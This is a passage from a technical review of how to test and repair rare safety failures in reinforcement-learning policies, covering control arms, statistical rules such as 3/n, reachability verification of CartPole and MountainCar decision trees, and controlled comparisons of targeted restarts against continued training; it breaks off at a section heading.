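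In one CRAX task, a simulated humanoid must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods that account for the limit. All four ended within it, but three had exceeded it during training, and one of those, P3O, exceeded it by more than the threshold itself on average. FOCOPS, the only method that never exceeded the limit, barely learned the task. A low violation count therefore means little without the reward, because an agent that hardly moves will rarely exceed the limit.

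The choice of task matters too. On two of the eight CRAX tasks, at the easiest level, even PPO without any safety limit finished below the threshold, so no safety method could show a benefit there. Before comparing repairs, researchers should check that the original agent fails often enough in their tests for an improvement to show.

The CRAX measure can miss rare failures because it uses average costs. An agent with one serious accident in 10,000 episodes can stay far below the threshold and score zero. Counting individual violations, as Daneshmand and colleagues do with falls, avoids this problem. However, a count may put targeted repair at a disadvantage, because half of its episodes may begin just before an accident, and many of the early ones will end in an accident. In a simulator those accidents waste only computing time, but on a physical robot they could outweigh the benefit of the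 repair.

### Control arms that separate causes

Equal budgets do not separate the effects of starting episodes midway, of choosing those starts near failures and of adding a penalty. For that, researchers need several groups of runs, called arms, which begin from the same original policies and get the same budget:

| Arm | Where episodes start | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starts | Usual starts | Usual |
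| Uniform restarts | Half at usual starts, half at states drawn evenly from recorded episodes | Usual |
| Failure-directed restarts | Half at usual starts, half near known failures | Usual |
| Penalty without restarts | Usual starts | Usual, minus a penalty for violations |
| Full repair | Half at usual starts, half near known failures | Usual, minus the same penalty |

Comparing uniform restarts with ordinary starts isolates the benefit of beginning midway through an episode, which gives the agent more practice at late stages. Comparing failure-directed restarts with uniform restarts isolates the benefit of knowing where the agent fails. If both kinds of restart perform equally well, developers can skip the search for failures. The restarts in both arms should need the same amount of replay, or the arms will again use different numbers of simulator steps.

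A repair that uses both restarts and a penalty should be compared with the penalty alone, as in König and colleagues' CartPole experiment. This comparison does not show what the restarts would achieve alone, and their effect may depend on the penalty. Suppose that agents fail in 8% of tests after ordinary training, 6% with restarts, 7% with the penalty and 1% with both. Adding the separate gains would predict 5% with both. When Daneshmand and colleagues removed and combined the parts of SafeExplorer, the effects did not simply add up, and the part that contributed most differed from robot to robot.

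### Tuning and choosing candidates

Patterson and colleagues recommend trying at least the same number of combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, for every method. Targeted repair adds settings, including the share of restarts, the number of steps to go back before a failure and the size of a penalty. Trying three values of each makes 27 combinations, so the control should also get 27, for example by varying the learning rate, the entropy bonus and PPO's limit on each update.

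Small changes to hyperparameters can reverse a ranking. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's update limit from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task in which a robot pushes a block, three methods' rewards rose from 25–34 to about 81, overtaking the previous leader. Daneshmand and colleagues tried three values of one setting for each of two rival recovery methods. On HalfCheetah, the best value raised one method's average reward from 1,500 to 3,544 and cut its average falls from 2,852 to 1,557. SafeExplorer averaged only 15.3 falls, so the tuning did not change the conclusion about safety in this case.

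The budget should also include tuning. Testing 27 combinations of settings with three runs each, at 1 million samples per run, takes 81 million samples, far more than the 3.5 million steps used for the repair itself.

Researchers also often save several versions of a policy during training and keep the one that does best in a test. This favors the method with more versions to choose from. Suppose every version fails in 2% of episodes and the test has 100 episodes. A single version has a probability of $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, of passing without a failure. With ten versions and independent tests, the probability that at least one passes is about 76%, although none is safer than the others. Repair and control therefore need the same number of versions and the same selection test.

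The result of that test also overestimates safety, because the winner scored well partly by luck. Patterson and colleagues describe a common remedy for the same problem in tuning, which is to choose the settings with one set of runs and evaluate them with new random seeds. This removes the overestimate, but it does not show whether the chosen settings were the best. The equivalent for candidate policies is a final test on episodes that were not used to choose the winner.

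### Failures for training and failures for testing

An agent that has practiced a particular failure thousands of times may have memorized how to recover from it. Developers therefore have to set some failures aside before the repair starts and use them only for testing. They should split the failures by cause or by region, because two states one step apart in the same episode are nearly identical. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the test mainly measures memory.

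Developers should also run the original policy on the held-out test. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, it may have failed once from a state from which it succeeds nine times out of ten. The search records that failure, but the agent will probably do better on a second attempt without any training. Unless developers measure this effect, they may credit the improvement to the repair.

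The held-out failures all come from searching the original policy, so the repaired agent and its control also need fresh searches for new weaknesses, with the same budget for each. Tests from ordinary starting states are needed too, to check that the agent can still do its normal work.

A test without a single failure does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, it gets through $n$ independent episodes without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

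$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With one failure, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. The CartPole policy violated its constraint from 12 of 100 million starts, and ruling out a failure rate that low would take about 25 million episodes without a violation.

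Tests for failures in a rare state are far more informative when they start in that state. An agent that reaches a dangerous state once in 10,000 episodes and always fails there still has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 ordinary episodes without a failure. If another agent starts in that state 1,000 times and never fails, its failure rate there is probably below 0.3%. As long as ordinary episodes reach the state only once in 10,000, it then causes at most about 3 failures per 10 million episodes. This calculation covers only one state, so tests from ordinary starts are still needed to check for other failures.

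The rule also requires that the episodes be independent and their number fixed in advance. It does not hold if the developers used the same episodes to choose the policy.

### Training runs and pairs

The 3/n rule applies to one finished policy. To learn whether a repair method works in general, researchers have to repeat the training, because the same method can produce a good agent in one run and a bad one in the next. The unit of replication is therefore the independent training run, so ten runs with 1,000 test episodes each provide ten observations of the method, not 10,000. If all ten repairs start from the same original policy, they show only how well the method repairs that policy.

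Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, and about 5% of runs went very badly. A batch of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no bad run, and such a batch makes DQN look better and more consistent than it is. The researchers needed about 30 runs to estimate the average accurately. The formula for failures in episodes also applies to runs, so after ten good runs, the share of bad runs could still be as high as 26%.

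Some researchers summarize their results by leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can hide the catastrophic runs, and those runs matter most in a study of safety.

Averages over a few runs are also unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues trained their methods 20 times on each of eight tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval of the final score narrowed as they added runs. On average, the interval was ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20 because the first three happened to agree. In the SafeExplorer experiments, one variant earned an average reward of 3,870 on HalfCheetah in a batch of five runs and 2,608 in a batch of ten.

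Pairing gets more information out of the same number of runs. Each repair run and its control begin from the same original policy and use the same random seed, and the analysis looks at the difference within each pair. In this invented example, the entries are failure rates on held-out tests:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended training | 12% | 3% | 8% | 5% | 10% | 7.6% |
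| Targeted repair | 9% | 1% | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5.0% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |

The original policies differ greatly in how hard they are to fix. An analysis that ignores the pairs treats these differences as noise, and its 95% confidence interval for the benefit of repair runs from about −2.3 to 7.5 percentage points, which includes zero. A paired t-test uses only the within-pair differences in the bottom row and gives an interval from 1.5 to 3.7 points.

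Two runs that share a seed soon diverge, because once the agents choose different actions, they encounter different states, and the same random numbers no longer produce the same events. The paired t-test also assumes that the differences between pairs are roughly normally distributed, and five pairs are too few to check this. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few when a method occasionally fails badly.

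## Unsafe behavior found in policies that were already trained for long

Random testing takes millions of episodes to rule out a very rare failure. A verifier can avoid running them because it calculates the outcomes of all the allowed starting states at once. König and colleagues used a verifier to inspect CartPole policies that already had near-maximal returns. Other researchers have inspected policies at several points during training to see whether unsafe behavior disappears as reward rises.

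### How reachability analysis works

Reachability analysis calculates, one step at a time, every state that a policy could reach from the allowed starts. If $S_i$ is the set of possible states after $i$ steps, the next set is

$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s,\pi(s)) : s \in S_i \,\}$$

where $f$ is the environment's transition rule, which gives the next state for each state and action. The set usually contains infinitely many states, so the program cannot go through them individually. For CartPole, König and colleagues represent it with boxes, each of which stores a lower and an upper limit for every state variable. The calculation begins with a single box in which all four variables lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

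At each step, the program cuts the boxes along the thresholds of the policy's decision tree, so that the policy takes the same action everywhere within each piece. It applies that action to each piece and encloses the results in a new box. If one box lies inside another and both came from the same action, the program drops the smaller one. It then checks whether any box overlaps the forbidden region, where the pole leans too far or the cart is off its track. If none does, it moves on to the next step. The number of steps completed before the first overlap is the number of verified safe steps.

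A "safe" verdict is a proof because the boxes contain every state the policy can reach. But they may also contain states it cannot reach, so an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm unless somebody finds an actual episode that breaks the constraint. Suppose a cart's position $x$ is between 0 and 1 and its speed $v$ is always $-x$, so its next position, $x+v$, is always 0. A box stores the ranges of $x$ and $v$ separately, so the program allows for every combination and calculates that the next position is between −1 and 1. If the forbidden region begins at 0.5, the program returns "unsafe" even though the cart's next position is always 0.

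In CartPole, the median of this error is at most 0.02% of a box's width per step. The error grows over many steps because a box that slightly overlaps a threshold produces an extra piece with a different action, which the program must also follow. A common remedy is to divide the starting region into smaller boxes, but Marzari and colleagues note that the number of verification calls can grow exponentially in the worst case. König and colleagues took 18 CartPole policies and divided the part of the starting region that led to the first reported violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes got past the step at which the original calculation had reported a violation. The number of verified safe steps therefore depends on the precision of the calculation as well as on the policy.

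False alarms were rarer in MountainCar, where the researchers used zonotopes, which are shapes with slanted sides that can preserve the link between position and speed. Of the 2,737 starting regions without a proof, 98.6% contained an actual episode in which the car missed the goal.

### Six CartPole policies with near-maximal return

König and colleagues trained 21 decision trees with VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network, and 32 policies with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly with PPO. From each group they chose three policies with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it verified one for only 27. All six were safe for the first 10 steps, the horizon that an earlier study of VIPER trees had used. For some of the policies, the verifier ran out of memory before it finished, so their true number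 of safe steps may be higher.

The researchers found actual violations for two of the six policies. One was the policy with 12 known bad starts in 100 million. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.012% chance of revealing that failure, and a test of a million episodes has about an 11% chance.

Both policies with confirmed violations were VIPER trees, which had learned by copying a neural network, so their failures may come from imperfect copying. The verifier works only on trees and could not check whether the network had the same weaknesses. The three SYMPOL trees had learned from reward for 50 million steps, the equivalent of 100,000 full-length episodes, but the only evidence against them is the lack of a safety proof. The MountainCar policies had confirmed failures after reinforcement learning, but they had trained for only a million steps and failed often.

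The confirmed violations occurred despite a near-maximal return. The inspection cannot establish that they would have persisted after another 50 million training steps, or that targeted practice would have removed them. König and colleagues address both questions with fine-tuning runs.

### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives an older, clearer example of a rare failure after long reinforcement learning. A simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 110,000 random episodes would have had a 37% chance of finding no falls. In repeat evaluations with five agents, random testing needed between 60,000 and 180,000 episodes on average to find one failure.

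They then developed a faster search. While an agent trained, they recorded its starting poses and whether it fell, and used these records to train a second network to predict falls. Most of the recorded falls came from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. To test the finished agent, they drew many random poses and ran only those the network rated most dangerous. The median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. This kind of search would add very little to the budget of a targeted repair, since it reuses data from ordinary training.

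The prediction works only if the finished agent fails in situations similar to those in which its earlier versions failed. Its success suggests that long training had made falls much rarer without eliminating their underlying pattern. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting the finished agent from the exact poses in which it had fallen during training, beginning with the most recent. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce one fall, so ordinary training had corrected nearly all of those individual failures. Many of the poses were probably easy ones from which only an early version of the agent would fall. More training might have made the remaining falls rarer still, but the experiment did not test this.

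### When safety stopped tracking reward

Reachability analysis follows a policy over many steps, which requires a lot of computation for neural networks. Step-wise verification requires less because it examines one decision at a time, checking whether the network chooses a forbidden action anywhere in a specified region of inputs. Marzari and colleagues point out that this cannot detect violations that build up over many steps.

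In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) tracked safety during training by evaluating single decisions. They defined the safe rate as the percentage of an input region, by volume, in which the network obeys a given rule, and the violation rate as the percentage in which it breaks the rule. They trained neural networks on three tasks with Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and repeated each training run with five random seeds.

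| Task | Rule | Safe rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | When the pole leans close to its limit, push the cart so as to right it | Followed reward |
| Robot navigation without a map | With obstacles close in front and on one side, turn to the other side | Fell while the success rate stayed high |
| Robot arm | Do not turn a joint beyond its limit | Similar to navigation |

Safe rates were high at first because the untrained agents hardly moved. As the agents learned their tasks, safe rates rose and fell with success rates. In navigation, the safe rate stopped following the success rate around training epoch 25,000. The robot was already reaching its targets reliably, but it began to learn shorter paths that ran closer to obstacles, and its safe rate dropped.

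In the logistic model of a rare state, this corresponds to a negative $c$, where learning from ordinary episodes worsens the agent's response to danger. Further training on the same objective lowered the navigation policy's safe rate. This did not necessarily cause more crashes, because the safe rate weights every part of the input region equally, including situations the robot may never encounter, and the success rate stayed high.

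The safe rate was also an estimate. The researchers divided the input region into small parts, sampled points in each and treated the highest and lowest outputs as the limits for that part. Sampling can miss violations between the points, so a high safe rate does not prove that a policy is safe. But on a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the estimates were within 1% of a formal verifier's results.

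### Unsafe regions that moved during training

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) later examined both how many inputs were unsafe and where they were. They trained agents with PPO in Jumping World, a small grid in which an agent moves to a target and must avoid randomly placed obstacles. The agent receives its approximate position, the target's position and four sensor readings that show whether neighboring cells contain obstacles. The safety rule is never to move toward an obstacle that the sensors detect.

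The researchers tested 25 policies, five from each of five training runs, for 500 episodes each. Every policy made about 120,000 moves without a collision. By the 3/n rule, 500 episodes without a collision are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode. A verifier then found inputs for which the agents broke the safety rule. The Adversarial Rate is the percentage of the input region that these inputs occupy, and its average for each training run was between 0.05% and 0.09%. When the researchers started the agents near those inputs, the collision rate rose from zero to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

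They repeated the test with a simulated robot that navigates without a map. Its agents collided in 1–2% of ordinary tests, but in 17–23% of tests that began near inputs the verifier had flagged. These weak spots differed from agent to agent. When the researchers started four agents from inputs flagged for a fifth, the four collided only 1–3% of the time. Developers therefore could not have used one search to find the weak spots of several of these agents.

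To see how the unsafe regions changed late in training, Corsi and colleagues trained new Jumping World agents and applied the verifier to versions from updates 440, 460, 480 and 500. They divided the grid into 64 cells and mapped the Adversarial Rate in each. The rate fell by more than half in one cell near the lower left, while another near the upper right rose from almost zero to slightly above the first cell's final rate.

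The unsafe regions did not steadily shrink as they moved. Averaging the published values over all 64 cells gives the following result, with the value at update 440 set to 100:

| Update | 440 | 460 | 480 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe share | 100 | 52 | 72 | 92 |

The policy at update 460 had about half as many unsafe inputs as the policy at update 440, but after another 40 updates the number had risen almost back to its earlier level. All of these versions performed similarly in ordinary tests, so a developer could not have used their reward to decide which one to keep.

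Because the unsafe regions move during training, extended training can remove one weakness and introduce another. A repair based on failures from update 440 may train the agent on situations it already handles by update 500, so developers need to search again after each round of training, as König and colleagues do. Corsi and colleagues suspect that retraining on one unsafe region may move it elsewhere. They did not test this, and they stress that their results do not mean safe training is impossible. Training lasted only 500 updates, and the regions might stop moving in a longer run.

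Their results seem to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, whose search depended on failures staying similar during training, but the two studies count different things as failures. Uesato and colleagues counted actual falls from ordinary starting poses, and a pose that is physically hard to balance in remains hard for every version of the agent. In Jumping World, the failures are errors in a trivially easy decision, so nothing in the task determines where they occur. How long a list of failures stays useful may therefore depend on whether the failures come from hard situations or from quirks of one network.

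### A training signal that reinforced near-failures

Sometimes an agent keeps failing because its training objective gives too much weight to the behavior that precedes a failure. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) examined this problem in Scaling-CRL, a method for training very deep networks to reach goals. A Scaling-CRL agent learns from its own past runs. The program picks a moment in a run and a place the agent reached later, then treats the action at that moment as a good way of getting there.

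The experiments used 12 simulated robot tasks in which a fall or another unsafe event ends the episode. In the four humanoid tasks, Scaling-CRL's survival time stayed low throughout training, with final averages between 112 and 146 of a possible 1,000 steps. In one task with a four-legged robot, the agent reached its goal in 87% of episodes but survived for an average of 422 steps, because it often ran to the goal and then fell or crashed.

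Li and colleagues attribute this to the way Scaling-CRL handles runs that end early. The method chooses later places at random and prefers those that come soon. If a run continues for $L$ more steps before a failure, the probability that a randomly chosen later moment falls before the failure is

$$Z = 1-\gamma^{L},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments. For a run that fails after 10 steps, $Z$ is about 0.10, and for one that lasts 200 steps it is about 0.87. Scaling-CRL ignores the difference and gives both runs a total weight of 1. Relative to the longer run, the short one counts about nine times as much as it should. Early in training, most runs are short and end in a fall. The agent learns from them, produces more runs like them and learns from those too. The researchers call this cycle "catastrophic failure bootstrapping" and describe the humanoid results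 as consistent with it.

An experiment that added the missing factor supports their explanation. They added the logarithm of an estimate of $Z$ to the score the agent uses to choose actions, which lowers the score of actions that tend to lead to early failure. In a humanoid task with smaller networks, this raised average survival from 114 to 397 steps. The full method, which also gives short runs less weight when the program learns to score actions, raised it to 413 steps.

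If this explanation is right, longer training with the original signal would probably not have helped much, because each new batch of short runs would receive the same excessive weight. Restarting episodes just before a fall could make the problem worse by adding more short runs. But these humanoids fell in most episodes and spent little time at their goals, so they are not examples of a rare failure hidden by a high reward. The researchers had made falls more likely by reducing friction and weakening the humanoid's motors. They trained every agent from scratch, so their results don't show whether the corrected signal would fix an agent that had already learned to fall.

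## A controlled comparison in which only the starting states differ

König and colleagues fine-tuned the same policies in two ways. The policies were all SYMPOL decision trees that a verifier could not prove safe. In one group of runs, half of the training episodes started near violations that the verifier had found. In the control group, called Uninformed, every episode started in the usual place. Both groups had the same reward, random seeds and number of training steps per round, so a difference in their results probably comes from the starting states.

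### The loop

The researchers' method, VESPA, works in rounds. Each round begins with a 200-step reachability analysis that records the actions leading to each box of possible states. When a box overlaps the forbidden region, the program keeps only the overlapping part and calculates backward from it, undoing the recorded actions, latest first. In CartPole, it goes back ten steps and stores the resulting region.

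PPO then trains the tree for 100,000 steps, starting half of the episodes at random points in the stored regions. An episode that starts midway can last only for the number of steps that remained in the original episode. If the first violation comes at step 65, for example, the stored region belongs to step 55, and an episode from there lasts at most 145 steps. These restarts don't require replaying the earlier steps.

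Next, the verifier checks the new tree. In CartPole, the new tree replaces the old one if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. In MountainCar, the researchers divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 equal regions, and the new tree has to be safe when starting in more of these regions than the old tree. If the new tree fails, the program discards it, along with its 100,000 steps of training, and trains the old tree again with a different random seed. The loop stops when the verifier has a complete proof, or after 11 rounds in CartPole and five in MountainCar.

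Such a check is especially useful for decision trees. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SYMPOL, explains that changing one split near the top of a tree can send many states down a different path. A round of practice near one violation can therefore change the agent's behavior in unrelated states.

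### How far back to start

In CartPole, a violation shows up soon after the mistakes that caused it. Ten steps worked best there in a random search over 25 combinations of settings.

In MountainCar, the delay can be much longer. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the documentation of the standard version, gives the car's speed at the next step as

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.0015\,a_t - 0.0025\cos(3x_t)$$

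where $x_t$ is the car's position and $a_t$, between −1 and 1, is how hard the agent pushes. Full power adds 0.0015 per step, but on the steepest part of the hill gravity takes away 0.0025. The car therefore cannot drive straight up, and a badly timed push in the first swing may cost it an entire extra swing. Ten steps before time runs out, only a car already on its final climb could still reach the goal. König and colleagues therefore fixed the look-back at 200 steps without tuning it.

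Because this leads back to the ordinary starting positions, the MountainCar runs test whether an agent should practice more often from the ones that the verifier cannot yet prove safe. They do not test restarts in the middle of an episode.

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared restarting a simulated driver at different points before a failure. From the restart point, their method tries several driving styles and trains the policy to imitate the attempts that succeed. They argue that a restart can also come too early, because it then adds many decisions unrelated to the failure. On a benchmark with a maximum of 100 points, restarts 10, 30 and 50 decisions before the failure gave scores of 62.8, 65.2 and 64.6.

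Choosing the distance separately for each failure gave the best score, 66.6. The program restarts from the latest stored state whose critic estimate is at or above the midpoint between the highest estimate before the failure and the estimate at the failure. For instance, if the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the program restarts from the last stored state with an estimate of at least 0.5. Using one distance for all failures, as in VESPA, is simpler, but that distance may be wrong for many of them.

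Other methods let the designer choose the distance or avoid choosing a single one. *BaRC* (2018), which also calculates backward to find training starts for robots, treats the distance as a setting and leaves its tuning to future work. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded movements and spread the restarts for each failure over the second in which it happened and the ten seconds before. This targeting had no clear benefit. Three runs without it reached the performance target sooner, after an average of 1,900 iterations rather than 2,067, but had 18 failures in later tests rather than 9. The runs without it still directed some restarts to places where the agent had failed during training, so they did not test ordinary starts alone.

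### CartPole: deeper proofs and lower returns

The CartPole policies came from 12 training runs of 50 million steps each. König and colleagues used two versions of each tree, an unpruned one and one from which a program had pruned the branches that do not affect its actions. They fine-tuned each version with two random seeds, which gave 48 runs per group. They had excluded 13 other training runs because the verifier ran out of memory on those policies before it found a violation. The experiment therefore covers policies with violations that the verifier could find relatively early.

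The main measure is the number of verified safe steps, averaged over the 48 runs:

| Round | Targeted: verified steps | Control: verified steps | Targeted runs at memory limit | Control runs at memory limit | Pairs won by targeted / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | ≥ 79.0 | ≥ 70.7 | 17 | 10 | 18 / 6 |
| 2 | ≥ 85.1 | ≥ 74.5 | 26 | 14 | 24 / 7 |
| 3 | ≥ 86.2 | ≥ 76.9 | 30 | 15 | 26 / 5 |
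| 5 | ≥ 90.4 | ≥ 79.8 | 37 | 16 | 23 / 3 |
| 11 | ≥ 92.7 | ≥ 85.2 | 40 | 26 | 14 / 2 |

The targeted group reached an average of 85.1 steps after two rounds, or 200,000 training steps, while the control needed ten rounds, or a million training steps, to reach the same average. Neither group produced a policy that the verifier could prove safe for all 200 steps.

The averages are lower bounds because the verifier often ran out of memory. If it had proved a policy safe for 90 steps when this happened, the researchers recorded 90 and ended the run, although the true number could be higher. By the last round, the verifier had run out of memory in 40 of the 48 targeted runs and 26 of the control runs, so the size of the final difference between the groups without the memory limit is unknown.

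The limit also affects the paired comparisons, in which both runs start from the same policy with the same seed. If the targeted run has at least 90 verified steps and the control has exactly 80, the targeted run wins. If the control has exactly 95, the order is unknown, as it always is when both numbers are lower bounds. A run can therefore win only if the other run's number is exact. At the end, 22 control runs had exact numbers but only eight targeted runs did, which partly explains why the targeted runs won 14 comparisons and the controls won two.

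The first round gives a fairer comparison because the limit had ended fewer runs and every run had received the same amount of training. The targeted runs won 18 of the 38 pairs they could have won, and the controls won 6 of 31. This still favors targeted starts, but all 48 pairs come from 12 original training runs, so they are not independent tests.

The targeted group achieved deeper proofs but lost more return. Its average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, while the control group's fell to 477. The median was 492 for the targeted group and 500 for the control, so a few badly damaged policies account for much of the drop. König and colleagues suggest that returns fell because fine-tuning episodes end at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. This limit applied to both groups, so it cannot by itself explain why the targeted group lost more. The targeted group's episodes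 from the stored regions were even shorter and gave the agent less practice in ordinary states.

The rule for accepting a new tree probably contributed, because it depends only on the number of verified steps. A tree that balances the pole less well over 500 steps can be accepted if at least as many of its steps are verified. The control's average return also fell at first, to 462 after four rounds, and then partly recovered. By then the memory limit had ended 34 of the targeted runs, so most of them had no later rounds to recover in.

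### MountainCar: most of the gain came from ordinary starts

The MountainCar experiment combined six original training runs, two versions of each tree and five fine-tuning seeds, for 60 runs per group. The verifier did not reach the memory limit here, and many runs ended with a complete proof.

| Round | Targeted: starts proven safe | Control: starts proven safe | Targeted: complete proofs | Control: complete proofs |
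|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 85.9% | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 94.5% | 92.8% | 36 | 23 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 45 | 32 |
| 4 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 49 | 39 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 53 | 46 |

In the first round, the share of starting states proven safe rose by 31.5 percentage points with targeted starts and by 30.2 without them. Fine-tuning from ordinary starts thus achieved about 96% of the improvement achieved with targeted ones. Return rose from 84 to 92 in both groups.

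The small difference is less surprising in view of how often each group practiced from the problematic starts. At the outset, the verifier could not prove 44% of the starting positions safe, so about 44% of the control's episodes began in one of them. In the targeted group, the share was

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.443 \approx 0.72.$$

The targeted agents had only 1.6 times as much practice from the starts they still had to fix. The ratio grows as failures become rarer. For an agent with 1% of its starts left to fix, targeting raises the share of episodes that begin there from 1% to about 50%. The results are consistent with the logistic model of a rare state, which predicts this pattern. Targeted starts made little difference to the average share of safe starts, but the targeted group had 45 complete proofs after three rounds, almost as many as the control had after five.

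Generalization probably helped the control as well. Marton and colleagues show a SYMPOL tree for this task that pushes the car in the direction it is already moving and adjusts the force mainly by position. This rule works from many starting positions, so an agent that learns it from some starts can apply it to others.

The final result of 53 proofs in the targeted group against 46 in the control is weak evidence that the starting states made a difference. In 42 pairs, both runs ended with a proof, after an average of 2.2 rounds in the targeted group and 2.7 in the control. Of the remaining pairs, 11 ended with a proof only in the targeted run and four only in the control. If the starting states made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. That figure assumes the pairs are independent, but they come from only six original training runs.

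The advantage also depended on pruning, although the pruned and unpruned versions choose the same actions. The targeted group had 26 proofs to the control's 25 with pruned trees, and 27 to 21 with unpruned trees. In CartPole, by contrast, targeted starts had the larger advantage with pruned trees. König and colleagues found no systematic effect of pruning after correcting for the number of comparisons. This variation shows that the estimated benefit is imprecise.

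### How the control differs from extended training

The control isolates the effect of starting states within the VESPA loop. It does not show what the original training would have achieved if it had simply continued, because the loop changes several other things:

| | Continuing the original training | CartPole control | MountainCar control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at a violation | Unchanged | −100 | Unchanged |
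| Longest episode | 500 or 999 steps | 200 steps | 200 steps |
| Critic | Kept | New | New |
| Choice of policy | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier |
| Unsuccessful rounds | Part of the training | Discarded | Discarded |

Some of these changes probably helped the control. The verifier lets the loop keep lucky improvements and undo harmful changes. Suppose a round of ordinary training has a 20% chance of producing a tree with a deeper proof. The chance of at least one such tree in 11 rounds is about 91%, even if training on average makes the policy no safer. The improvement would be real, because a proof does not depend on which test episodes the researchers drew, but much of it would come from the verifier rather than the additional training.

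The shorter episodes may explain part of the large gain in MountainCar. A car that reaches the goal at step 250 earns the 100-point reward under the original rules, which allow 999 steps, but in fine-tuning the episode ends before the car gets there. This can teach the agent to reach the goal sooner, although the effect depends on how the program values the state where it cuts an episode off. In CartPole, the penalty of −100 may have contributed to the control's gain of 21 verified steps.

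Other changes probably held the control back. Its training data still came from ordinary starts, so it needed a new critic less than the targeted group did. Discarding a round also loses any useful learning in it. An uninterrupted run could pass through a temporarily worse policy on the way to a better one, but the loop returns to the old policy whenever it discards a round.

Fine-tuning was also short, adding at most 1.1 million steps over eleven rounds to the 50 million of the original CartPole training, or 2.2%. A control of that length cannot show what another 50 million steps would do. The original training provides some indirect evidence. SYMPOL trees averaged the maximum return of 500 after a million steps in Marton and colleagues' tests, and König and colleagues' much longer runs still produced policies without a safety proof. But König and colleagues kept the version of each policy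 with the best return, which may have come from well before the end of training, and they did not verify earlier versions to see whether safety was improving.

In MountainCar, five rounds add as many as 0.5 million steps to the original million, which is a substantial extension. But the original policies failed often, and König and colleagues required only that they reach the goal in time in at least 10% of episodes. The control's strong performance therefore shows that additional training can fix common failures in an agent with little training. After four rounds, 21 control runs still lacked a proof, and on average about 6% of their starting states remained unproven. At that rate, an agent would begin about 30 of every 500 ordinary episodes in one of these states, so even the late rounds mostly did not test rare failures.

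Matching the number of training steps also doesn't account for the time verification takes. In CartPole, the verifier took a median of 180 seconds per policy, so an initial check and one after each of 11 rounds would take 36 minutes. Marton and colleagues report that a million steps of SYMPOL training took less than 30 seconds on average. At 30 seconds per million, 36 minutes would be enough for 72 million steps, more than the whole original training. This is only a rough estimate because hardware and settings affect both times. Developers who need a proof anyway can't avoid most of the verification time, but others could use it for extended training. The experiment did not include a control that received this extra training time.

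### A plainer control in a driving simulator

Wei and colleagues compared targeted starts with a control closer to extended training. Their original driving policy had learned from 100 billion simulated decisions. One group continued ordinary PPO for another billion. A second group used the same algorithm and budget but also restarted episodes eight decisions before a failure. Neither group had a verifier to select policies. Each had three runs, and the researchers tested them on two sets of 1,000 driving tasks:

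| Policy | Score on highly interactive tasks | Score on random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 66.8 |
| Continued PPO | 58.7 | 68.2 |
| PPO with restarts near failures | 58.5 | 68.3 |

The restarts made almost no difference, probably because they came too late for the most common failure. In the interactive tasks, the original policy ran out of time in 23% of cases, often because it kept waiting for other vehicles, and caused a collision in about 4%. Eight decisions cover 0.8 seconds of an episode that lasts about nine seconds. A car that has waited for eight seconds will usually be too far from its destination to reach it in the last 0.8 seconds.

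Starting earlier was not enough either. When Wei and colleagues used their full method but retried each failed drive in its original style, the score rose only to 59.8, compared with 66.6 when retries could use other styles. The policy apparently needed examples of different behavior, particularly more assertive driving, as well as practice in the right situations.

Continued PPO repaired some failures in the interactive tasks, including 30% of the collisions that the original policy had caused and 5% of its timeouts. In total, it repaired about 2.8% of all test cases. But it also failed in 3.7% of the cases that the original policy had completed safely, or about 2.5% of all cases. These new failures nearly offset the repairs, so the score barely changed.

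### A decisive control

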